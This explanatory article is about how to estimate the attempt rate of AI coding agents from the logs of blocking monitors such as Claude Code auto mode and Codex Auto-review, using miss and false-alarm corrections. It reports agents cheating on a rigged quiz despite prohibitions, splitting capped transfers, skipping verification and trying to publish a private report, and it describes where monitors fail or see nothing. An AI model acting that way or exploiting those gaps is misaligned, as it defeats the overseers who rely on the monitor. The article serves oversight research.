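# What the logs of a blocking monitor reveal about the AI model behind it

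## Why a low incident rate says little about a monitored model

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends data and starts or stops jobs on other machines, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last one. A wrong command can delete work or leak a password, so companies often put a monitor between the agent and the machine. This separate system checks each proposed action and can stop or alter it before it runs. Such monitors are one subject of AI control, the field of research on staying safe even if a model is untrustworthy.

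A monitor reduces harm without changing what the model tries to do. A company may report few incidents with a monitored agent because the agent rarely tries anything forbidden, or because it tries often and the monitor blocks it. Readers can't tell which from the incident count alone. The difference matters if the monitor fails, if someone removes it, or if the company deploys the same model elsewhere with a weaker one.

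### A session with a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent and lists actions from an internal incident log that such a monitor should stop. The session below is invented, but most of its steps come from that list. (A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task.)

A user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of a project's code, and then deploy a fix. The agent reads and searches files without a check, because these steps cannot change anything. It then lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them all. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The monitor blocks, or vetoes, the command, so it does not run.

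The agent receives the refusal, the reason for it and an instruction to find a safer path, so it deletes the local copies instead. Next, the deploy command fails a preliminary check, and the agent tries again with a flag that skips verification. The monitor blocks that too. The agent then requests an access key valid for thirty days, although the rules allow only one. The monitor changes thirty days to one and lets the request through. This is a clip, an intervention that replaces a proposed action with the nearest permitted one. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a check that runs before a tool call "can block or modify" it, which covers both kinds of intervention.

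Last, the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent cancels the job with the most similar name. The monitor allows this, and the job turns out to belong to a colleague.

The session contains four attempts, which are proposed actions that the rules forbid, whether or not they run. One of the four is an incident, which is an attempt that ran and had its forbidden effect. Neither word implies malice. An agent can make an attempt because it is overeager, makes a mistake, follows instructions an attacker planted in a file it read, or pursues some goal of its own, and Anthropic's monitor responds the same way in each case.

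Blocks are rare in ordinary use, and they seldom end the work. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The other 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which denied seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

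Rates make such counts comparable. The attempt rate, *a*, is the share of proposed actions that are attempts. The detection rate, *D*, is the share of attempts that the monitor stops, and the miss rate, *m*, is the share it lets through, so *m* = 1 − *D*. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of permitted actions that the monitor wrongly blocks. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions and a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. Both errors distort a count of blocks, which includes false alarms and leaves out misses.

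### Attempts multiplied by misses

An incident needs an attempt and a miss, which gives the basic identity:

incident rate = *a* × *m*

This calculation assumes that every attempt the monitor misses succeeds. Some will fail for other reasons, such as an expired password, so a fuller calculation would also multiply by the share of missed attempts that succeed.

Suppose Model A makes 10 attempts per million actions that its monitor should block, and the monitor misses half of them. Model B makes 500 such attempts per million actions, and its monitor misses 1%. Both models have an incident rate of 5 per million actions, even though Model B makes 50 times as many attempts.

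| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million actions | 10 | 500 |
| Miss rate of the monitor | 50% | 1% |
| Incidents per million actions | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts stopped per million actions | 5 | 495 |
| Incidents per million actions with no monitor | 10 | 500 |

The two models have the same incident rate. The last row is valid only if each model would behave the same way unmonitored as it does when monitored, which needs separate evidence. If it does, model B is fifty times as dangerous as model A.

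Model B's low incident rate depends on its monitor catching almost every attempt and almost never going offline. If each monitor went offline for 1% of actions, model A's rate would rise from 5 incidents per million to 5.05, while model B's would rise from 5 to 9.95. If model B were moved to model A's monitor, and that monitor also missed half of model B's attempts, model B's rate would rise from 5 incidents per million to 250.

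The incident rate sets a lower limit on the attempt rate. Since the miss rate *m* cannot exceed 1, five incidents per million actions imply at least five attempts per million. But the incident rate alone sets no useful upper limit. Estimating the attempt rate also requires the miss rate, and when the miss rate is low, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly. Five incidents per million actions imply 500 attempts per million if the monitor misses 1% of attempts, but 250 if it misses 2%.

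The monitor's miss rate is also an average over the attempts a particular agent makes, so it can differ between agents. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of the real overeager actions but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. A new model that made the same number of attempts could therefore cause more or fewer incidents under the same monitor if its attempts were of a different kind.

These rates all count actions, but users and companies often care more about sessions. The corresponding rate for sessions is the latent failure rate, which is the share of sessions that would end in harm if no monitor intervened. It can't be calculated directly from *a*, because one session can contain several attempts and some attempts would have done no damage.

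### Demands on a safety system

Safety engineers in the process industries have used the same multiplication for years. They apply it to a protective device, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A demand is an event that requires the device to respond. The accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability that the device fails on demand.

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* works through a typical case. (SIL stands for safety integrity level, a grade of reliability for protective systems.) Demands on a protective device come once in ten years. The device breaks once in 25 years on average, and engineers test it every year. If it breaks at a random moment between tests, it stays broken for half a year on average, so the probability that it is broken when a demand comes is about 0.04 × ½, or 2%. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.02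 = 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years.

In the analogy, an attempt is a demand and the miss rate is the probability of failure on demand. The formula has a separate term for the demand rate, so engineers who use it do not treat a low accident rate as proof that the plant upstream makes few demands. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a gas flare system in which a device that faces two demands a year may fail on one demand in 200. At twenty demands a year, it may fail on only one in 2,000 if the accident rate is to stay within the same limit. Model B's monitor, like the device at the higher demand rate, must miss a smaller share of attempts to keep the incident rate within the same limit.

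The formula has limits in industry that apply only partly to monitors. King raises the demand rate in the example to 100 a year. The formula then gives two accidents a year from a device that breaks once in 25 years, which makes no sense, because a working device handles every demand. The correct curve levels off at the device's own failure rate. A broken valve stays broken until somebody repairs it, so a hundred demands are not a hundred independent trials. An AI monitor judges each action separately, so its misses have no such ceiling. But it can have something like a broken state if it cannot recognise a certain kind of forbidden action. It may then miss that kind every time, and a yearly test may not find the gap.

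The formula's other condition is that the protective system must be adequately independent of the equipment it protects. Otherwise, a common cause can both create a demand on the protective system and disable it. This condition appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces text from the international standards body for electrical engineering.

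There seems to be a real risk that a coding agent and its monitor will make the same mistakes. The monitor that Anthropic describes is itself a Claude model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action, but two similar models could still misread the same vague request. If they do, misses will cluster on the actions that the agent is most inclined to propose, and a miss rate measured on other actions will be too low.

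### Attempts and effects in three experiments

Experiments have found a gap between attempts and incidents, though the evidence is more uneven than it appears from the headline figures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) brings together three of these experiments. It treats the rate of harmful effects as the product of the probability of an attempt and the probability that the attempt takes effect. This has the same form as *a* × *m*, except that the second factor covers everything in the environment that might stop an attempt.

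*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) provides the clearest case. Ivanov gave models a quiz about invented facts. The quiz program accepted only the answer "F", although the options ran from A to D, so no model could pass honestly. The prompt forbade cheating and warned of surveillance, a sandbox restricted access to the answer files, and a second program failed the model after two violations. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, while o3 tried in 4 of 25 and succeeded in 2.

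The two models attempted to cheat in 92% and 16% of runs but succeeded in 12% and 8%, so counting only successes would have made them look nearly alike. This is the same pattern as with models A and B, on a small scale. Both models faced the same defences, yet their success rates per attempt also differed, at 3 in 23 and 2 in 4, although these numbers are too small to support much. The defences did not cause every failure, because in some runs the model came close to cheating successfully and then gave up voluntarily. Ivanov also concedes that the set-up looks like a test, which may have affected how the models behaved.

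*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports more striking figures, but the gap between them is less certain. In the study, two older open-weight models handled transfers at a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. One version of the bank blocked every prohibited transfer, and another recorded prohibited transfers but let them through. On prompts that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases, and prohibited transfers took effect in 41%.

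Yu and colleagues took the 82% attempt rate from the blocking version and the 41% violation rate from the permissive one, where nothing should have stopped the other half of the attempts. Bouke treats the two figures as measurements of the same runs, which would mean that half the attempts failed. Yu and colleagues also report 50 scenarios per type of prompt in each version, yet give a sample of 100 for this comparison. If that 100 pools both versions, 41 violations in 50 permissive runs would appear as 41%, and the rate would be exactly half of 82% only because the denominator was doubled. The blocking version is enough to show that a low incident rate reveals little about a monitored model, because the model kept attempting prohibited transfers while the number that took effect was zero by design. Given the same prompts but no tools, the same model never gave advice that broke the rules.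 The prompts were deliberate stress tests, so the 82% doesn't indicate how often the model would attempt violations in everyday use.

Newer models can look very different from older ones. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks, for a total of 840 runs, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings they compared. Each task set a target that the agent could reach only by using a forbidden tool. The environment accepted no call to that tool in any run.

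Bouke attributes the low incident rate to a good barrier rather than to few attempts, because if the software blocks the tool, no violation can appear however often the agent tries. Bouke, who cites the study under an earlier title, adds that probing of the rules rose at the highest effort in every condition. The current version doesn't quite support this account. Xu and Wu describe a tool that would have worked, and in 30 runs a message told the agent that using it would count while there was still time to do so. With more effort, the agent more often took a permitted step, reading the rules more closely, which is not an attempt but might come before one. Where only the scoring rules mentioned that the forbidden tool counted, the share of runs that looked this up rose from 40 of 84 to 61 of 84 in one version of the model, and from 46 of 56 to all 56 in the other.

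So the zero probably reflects few attempts on these tasks, but it is harder to establish how few. A typical run had about 16 tool calls, so there were about 13,000 across all runs. Model B from the example above would make about seven attempts in that many actions, so the result is evidence that the tested model is not as bad as B. Model A would most likely make none, and the same is true of a model several times worse than A.

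Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from those that took effect, and 11 of those 23 did so in a scored record. The audit also covered 22 incident reports, which described the attempt that succeeded but did not give the number of earlier attempts or the number that the environment had blocked.

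## What intervention logs record and what they leave out

A monitor's log could record how often an agent tried something forbidden before it succeeded, information that Bouke found missing from incident reports. Whether it does depends on which actions reach the monitor and what the software records about each one. Both vary by product, as do the denominators companies use to calculate the block rates they publish.

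### An action's path through auto mode

In auto mode, which Claude Code now usually starts in, a monitor handles the approvals that a user would otherwise give. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each action goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first match decides. Rules written by the user or the company come first, and can allow an action, forbid it or require a human answer. Claude Code then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except in some protected locations. Most of the remaining actions, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests, go to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks them.

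The classifier's record therefore omits much of what the agent does. Most of the omitted actions are harmless, such as file searches, but Anthropic warns that a narrow rule, such as one that allows a test command, can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. A setting closes this gap by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier. By default, commands that would wipe a whole disk or home folder also bypass the classifier. Something else stops them, since Claude Code never approves them automatically, but the classifier's record may not show that the agent issued them.

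In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broad rules but keeps the narrow ones, so colleagues with different narrow rules can still send different shares of the same work to the classifier.

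The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The number of interventions in a log therefore depends on which stage was logged. In Anthropic's launch tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, but only 0.4% of harmless actions were still blocked after the second.

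Both stages receive the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. They do not receive the results that tools return, because an attacker could plant instructions there. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier therefore lacks the information to determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. To interpret that block, someone reading the log later needs more context than the monitor had.

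After a block, the agent usually receives only the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". Claude Code also denies an action when the classifier's answer is unreadable or a separate safety check refuses the request to the classifier. These denials involve no judgement of the action, and Claude Code leaves them off the list of recent denials that it shows the user. But a company can attach a script that runs on every denial, and according to Anthropic, that includes these. Two logs of the same session can therefore contain different numbers of denials, and a technical fault can raise the count in one of them without any change in the agent's behaviour.

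### Monitors at OpenAI and Cursor

Three other monitors differ from auto mode in what they check and when.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Actions that earlier rules leave undecided | User messages, most tool calls, project instructions | Before the action |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | Before the action |
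| Cursor Auto-review | Actions that allowlists and the sandbox leave undecided | The action in context, plus project files it opens | Before the action |
| OpenAI misalignment monitoring | Conversations with certain models | The model's reasoning and actions | Afterwards |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. When the reviewer denies a request, it returns its rationale, and Codex adds an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and either to continue in a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, so a log of its denials separates the two more cleanly than the script-based log in Claude Code. Codex keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation for the user to see, and by default it also saves transcripts of the review sessions. The transcripts are the better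 source for counting blocks, because the list would be incomplete for any conversation with more than ten denials.

The reviewer does not see actions inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) states that a model hiding its intent could act there unseen by the reviewer.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses a small model as a classifier to decide whether to allow an action. The classifier can open project files first, because a command to run a script may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe running the same test case through the classifier several times. They usually took a split result, such as six allows and four blocks, as a sign that the policy or prompt was unclear. The classifier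 must be similarly inconsistent on some live actions, but the log records only one verdict for each, so it doesn't show which verdicts might have changed on another run.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring checks conversations after the fact and can stop one that looks wrong, but the action may already have run by then, so it does not block actions in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that coverage depends on how a developer connects to the model. The system can stop the conversation in some set-ups and only sends alerts in others, and it does not cover requests through the Chat Completions interface. An alert identifies the request and gives a category of concern, but the reason can be blank. A field that marks the request as paused means only that OpenAI registered the stop, and the agent may not have stopped. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*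 adds that users on mobile, or under an agreement that OpenAI keeps no data, may get no detailed explanation. A count that treated these stops as prevented incidents would include some harm that had already happened.

### One system, several block rates

Trębacz and colleagues give two approval rates for Codex in use inside OpenAI. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it. If actions inside the sandbox count as well, the effective approval rate was 99.93%. The denial rate is therefore either 0.9% or 0.07%, a thirteenfold difference. Their snapshot of 10,000 actions yields several more rates from the same seven denials:

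| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Denials per reviewed action | 7 of 720 | 0.97% |
| Denials per action | 7 of 10,000 | 0.07% |
| Stops to ask the user, per reviewed action | 3 of 720 | 0.42% |
| Stops to ask the user, per action | 3 of 10,000 | 0.03% |

The rate per reviewed action can also change without any change in the agent. OpenAI advises teams whose reviewer handles too many routine requests to widen the sandbox slightly or add narrow rules. If a team does so and 400 of the 713 approved actions in the snapshot no longer need review, the same seven denials become 7 of 320 reviewed actions, or 2.2%. The rate per reviewed action has more than doubled, though the agent proposed the same actions and the rate over all actions is still 0.07%.

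The same problem affects comparisons between products. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, against 0.9% for Codex, but this doesn't show that agents in Cursor attempt forbidden actions four times as often. Gomes and McPeak say only that Cursor's classifier reviews a small share of actions. If that share were 1%, Cursor would block 0.04% of all actions, which is lower than Codex's rate across all actions. If it were 10%, Cursor would block 0.4%, which is several times Codex's rate.

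The amount of work counted as one action also varies. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of linked commands as one action. In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier reviews a program once, before the program runs, and does not review the tool calls inside it. If an agent starts bundling its work this way, the log will contain fewer actions for the same amount of work.

Other published figures count sessions. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that a team at Gusto, a business software company, analyzed its own session transcripts and found a denial in roughly 10% of those since mid-May 2026. At Cursor, about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. Gusto's figure includes every session with a denial, while Cursor's leaves out chats in which the agent found another way without interrupting the user.

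Vorwerck takes the Gusto figure of 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure can't show this by itself, because it would be the same if every denial were a false alarm.

Session rates depend heavily on session length. If each action has the same probability *p* of a block, independently of the others, the share of sessions of *n* actions with at least one block is

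1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.07%, as it is for Codex, 1.4% of 20-action sessions would include a block. The share rises to 10% for 150-action sessions, the same as Gusto's, and to about half for 1,000-action sessions. Real sessions vary in length at least this much. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who works in twenty-minute bursts and another at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If a company moves from short sessions to overnight ones, a larger share of its sessions will include a block even if the agent's behaviour per action stays the same.

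Blocks cluster within sessions because an agent that runs into a block often tries again. The formula assumes blocks are independent, so it overestimates the share of sessions with a block for a given number of blocks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows this effect in a small experiment. Three coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to break a rule, for example by using an access token they had found. A gate in front of a mock web service blocked and logged forbidden requests. The agents attempted forbidden requests in only five of the 90 task steps behind the gate, but the gate blocked 11 requests.

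All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each agent had 30 of the 90 steps, so the pooled rate of 5.6% combines 17% for OpenCode with zero for the other two. None of the 11 requests reached the service, so anyone with only the service's log would have counted no attempts by any of the three agents. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, and Dhuri treats them only as a description.

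The threshold for counting an event can change a rate more than any of these choices. According to IT Brief UK, an OpenAI monitor that checks internal coding sessions afterwards raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, in tens of millions of sessions. That is fewer than one in 10,000. Gusto's rate of one in ten counts every denial, however trivial, so we can learn very little about the two companies' agents by comparing the rates.

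### What the record of a block should contain

A case at Anthropic shows how much a sparse log can leave out about a block. After an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Companies can export a record of such decisions from Claude Code to their own systems. With the default settings Anthropic describes, the entry for this one would presumably give the name of the shell tool, the decision "reject" and the source "config". "Config" covers project settings, personal rules, company policy and the permission mode, and the entry doesn't show which applied. The command appears only if the company has turned on detailed logging. A reader of this default entry couldn't tell that the agent had tried to make a private report public, or even that the classifier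 was involved.

To get from blocks to a claim about the model, an analyst needs at least these six fields:

| Field | Why an estimate needs it | Where it is in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The full proposed action | To judge whether it broke a rule | In the export with detailed logging, or from a script that runs on each denial |
| Its context | The same command can be permitted in one task and forbidden in another | In the session transcript |
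| The monitor's score and version | To separate changes in the monitor from changes in the agent | No score in the exported decision; a debug log can name the classifier model |
| The reason for the block | To sort attempts by kind and set aside technical failures | Usually the name of a rule |
| What the agent did next | To tell a retry from a safer alternative | In the session transcript |
| The number of actions never reviewed | To calculate a rate over all actions | The source "config" does not separate them from reviewed ones |

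The monitor's version is easy to overlook. Auto mode launched with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, users can choose another model, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review instead. Anthropic also adds rules with new releases, such as one against asking a cloud machine for its credentials. So a company that updates the software may see more blocks the next day even though its agent has not changed.

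A count of rejections also misses clips, in which a check rewrites a proposed action and lets the new version through. Claude Code records these as acceptances. An analyst can find them only by comparing the action at the moment of decision with the one that ran, which also requires detailed logging.

### A minimum record for evaluations

Researchers who test agents in simulated environments control their own logs, but few separate blocked attempts from those that took effect. In Bouke's audit of 102 evaluations, 23 separated them, 12 only in part, so a stricter count would be 11. The other 79 include any that did not mention the distinction. The count of 23 is uncertain. A second reader who checked 30 of the evaluations agreed with the first only about three-quarters of the time on questions of this kind, and Bouke then recoded 50 evaluations from the original papers.

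Step-by-step data are even scarcer. Twenty-six evaluations released at least some, and nine of those let a reader estimate separately how often the agent tried and how often an attempt took effect. All but one of the nine, a study of reasoning effort with 840 runs, would first need their transcripts relabeled. Evaluations are also hard to compare because Bouke counted 17 different units for a single attempt, from one tool call to one minute of running time.

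Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for every step of a run, including the ordinary ones. Each row contains:

- identifiers for the run, the scenario, the model and the agent, and for any group of runs that share a task;
- whether the agent could complete the task within the rules;
- how many steps the agent may take, and whether it knows the limit;
- the number of the step;
- what happened: completion, a safe stop, a blocked attempt, an attempt that took effect, a stop by the monitor, ordinary continuation or something else;
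- whether a forbidden attempt had its effect;
- whether the agent tried to stop or ask for help, and whether the software let it;
- whether a monitor was absent, only watching, or ended the run;
- what followed a harmful effect, such as detection or recovery;
- whether the run ended by itself or reached its limit;
- a link to the raw data.

The entry for attempts to stop is based on a real case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only outcomes would make it look as if the model had refused to stop.

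For a deployed monitor, this record also needs fields for the monitor's score, version and reason, and a code for a clip. More seriously, its code for a blocked attempt assumes that the action was forbidden. The designer of an evaluation can decide in advance which actions are forbidden, but in everyday use the monitor's verdict is often the only one available, so the log would record every false alarm as an attempt by the agent. A deployed log should therefore keep the monitor's verdict in one field and leave another for a later reviewer's judgement.

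## Correcting the block rate for false alarms and misses

Until someone has judged the blocks in a log, an analyst can only estimate how many were real attempts. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence, and gave a correction that needs only the test's error rates. The same correction works for a monitor's block rate.

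### From the block rate to the attempt rate

A block is either a caught attempt or a false alarm. Attempts make up a share *a* of all actions and the monitor stops a share *D* of them, so caught attempts make up *aD* of all actions. Permitted actions make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the monitor wrongly blocks a share *F* of those. The block rate, *B*, is the sum:

*B* = *aD* + (1 − *a*)*F*

Solving for *a* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

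*a* = (*B* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

Subtracting *F* in the numerator removes the blocks that would occur even if the agent never attempted anything. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the rest to allow for misses.

Suppose auto mode blocks 0.6% of an agent's actions. With its published error rates, *F* is 0.4% and *D* is 83%, so *a* = 0.002 / 0.826, or about 0.24%. In 10,000 actions, the agent would make about 24 attempts, of which the monitor would stop 20 and miss four. The other 40 of the monitor's 60 blocks would be false alarms. Two-thirds of the blocks would therefore be mistakes, even though the monitor wrongly blocks only one permitted action in 250.

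The correction fails if *D* equals *F*, because the monitor then blocks the same share of actions whatever the agent does. It can also give impossible answers. If auto mode blocked only 0.3% of actions, *a* would be −0.12%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a result means the observed rate could not have arisen from the assumed error rates. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means that the error rates don't apply to this agent's work. Rounding negative estimates up to zero hides this problem.

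All three rates must also be calculated over the same kind of calls. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) contains 4,000 tool calls from real Claude Code sessions, of which only 2,110 would reach a reviewer under auto mode's routing rules. If 0.4% is the false alarm rate per reviewed call, the rate over all calls in this mix is 0.21%. A block rate of 0.6% over all calls would then imply an attempt rate of 0.47%, about twice the first estimate. Anthropic describes its 10,000 test calls as actual tool calls by employees, which could mean all calls or only reviewed ones.

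Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had this problem in *Catching One in Five*, with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They knew what share of recurring fault patterns an automated quality gate caught, but the formula requires the share of faulty turns it caught. They therefore treat their result as a rough illustration that the true defect rate could be 29% to 56% when a gate reports defects in 10% of cases.

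In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't help here, because it gives an estimate of zero or less when *B* is zero. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In a larger set of 220 conversations, a language model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate never used them. A log with no blocks is reassuring only if tests have shown that the monitor would catch the relevant kind of attempt.

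### Uncertainty when attempts are rare

A false alarm rate of 0.4% in 10,000 calls means about 40 false alarms. Sampling error alone gives the rate a 95% interval of roughly 0.29% to 0.54%. The estimate of *a* is 0.37% at the low end of that interval and 0.07% at the high end, a fivefold difference. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because "0.4%" could stand for any rate from 0.35% to 0.45%, and the estimate falls from 0.30% to 0.18% across that range.

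The miss rate looks like the weaker figure, because it comes from only 52 cases, but it matters much less. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which moves *a* only between 0.22% and 0.29%. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance, which Edwards and colleagues reproduce, shows why:

Var(*a*) = [*B*(1 − *B*)/*n* + *a*²*D*(1 − *D*)/*n*_D + (1 − *a*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*_F] / (*D* − *F*)²

Here *n* is the number of logged actions, *n*_D the number of known attempts used to test the monitor, and *n*_F the number of known permitted actions. The term for *D* contains *a*², which is very small when attempts are rare. With a log of 100,000 actions, the uncertainty in *F* accounts for 84% of the variance, the log for 13% and *D* for 3%. The standard error is 0.083 percentage points, and a log ten times as long would reduce it only to 0.078. A company can therefore improve its estimate more by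 testing its monitor on more permitted actions than by collecting more blocks.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models. It also proposes a way to divide a budget of labelled examples between estimating the two error rates. For the numbers above and equal labelling costs, the variance is lowest at about one known attempt for every 70 permitted actions.

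Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how a small sample of negatives can make the corrected rate very imprecise. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mainly because the estimate of the test's false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

The same difficulty caused a public dispute over an early Covid-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test's false positive rate was about 0.5%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the survey's revised interval for prevalence was 0.7% to 1.8%, while a later analysis of the same data gave 0.3% to 2.1%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability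 distribution for prevalence had a second peak at zero, so nearly all the positives could plausibly have been false. The block rate in the auto mode example is only one and a half times the false alarm rate, whereas the survey's positive rate was three times its false positive rate.

False alarms make up a larger share of blocks as attempts get rarer. If one action in 10,000 is an attempt, a million actions contain 100 attempts, and auto mode stops 83 of them. It also raises about 4,000 false alarms, so only 2% of its blocks stop real attempts.

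Models A and B from the first section make 10 and 500 attempts per million actions. Under auto mode's published error rates, their block rates would be 0.40% and 0.44%. The gap of 0.04 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in *F*, so neither rate alone would identify the more dangerous model. Comparing the two rates directly is more informative, because *F* cancels out if it is the same for both models. With a million actions from each, chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.04 points.

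But *F* may differ between the two agents. If one agent writes longer or stranger commands, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.44% of its permitted actions rather than 0.40%, that would produce the same gap with no difference in attempts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error from assuming equal rates can be. A judge model marked two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that used the same error rates for both put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

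The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the quantity equivalent to *D* − *F* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler shows that the bias from using the same error rates for different models grows in proportion to 1/(*D* − *F*), and recommends checking the judge separately on each model. Auto mode's published rates give a *D* − *F* of 0.83, which would amplify a difference in error rates between models only slightly, but the rates can be very different on harder work.

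### Where auto mode's error rates come from

Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. The monitor probably doesn't catch noticed and unnoticed actions equally often, which would make its catch rate on this set a biased estimate of its catch rate on all overeager actions.

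A later experiment by Anthropic allows a rough check. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and once in each session replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that testers had approved 800 of the commands auto mode blocked, so both caught the other 137. Auto mode therefore blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved. An evaluation built only from the refused commands would have given a miss rate of 4%, but the rate over all the commands was 11%.

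If the 52 cases understate misses by the same factor, the real miss rate is about 45% rather than 17%, and the estimate of *a* rises from 0.24% to 0.36%. The bias may be smaller, since some of the 52 came from later review rather than a hurried decision at a prompt. Medical tests have a similar weakness. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that the share of cases a test detects depends on how severe the disease is in those cases, so a test validated on obvious cases will look too good.

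Some harmful actions would be hard for anyone to notice in advance. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two that auto mode allowed. In one, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a tool, and the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a database command the user had requested also deleted three tables. A person at the prompt would probably have approved both, because the commands were exactly what the user had asked for. *D* does not reflect such cases unless the people who assemble the test set check what the commands actually did.

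The false alarm rate has a different weakness. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were benign. If it simply assumed so, the 0.4% is the block rate of its own traffic, which includes any real attempts that the monitor caught. This has a neat consequence. Write *a*₀ for the attempt rate in Anthropic's traffic. Putting that block rate into the correction in place of *F* gives

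(*a* − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

which is almost exactly *a* − *a*₀. The estimate of 0.24% would then show only how much more often this agent makes attempts than agents at Anthropic do. If *a*₀ were 0.1%, the true attempt rate would be 0.34%.

*SWE-BENIGN* also calls its actions benign, although the fields for harm labels are still empty. It warns that a block rate measured on the set is not a false alarm rate for a deployed monitor.

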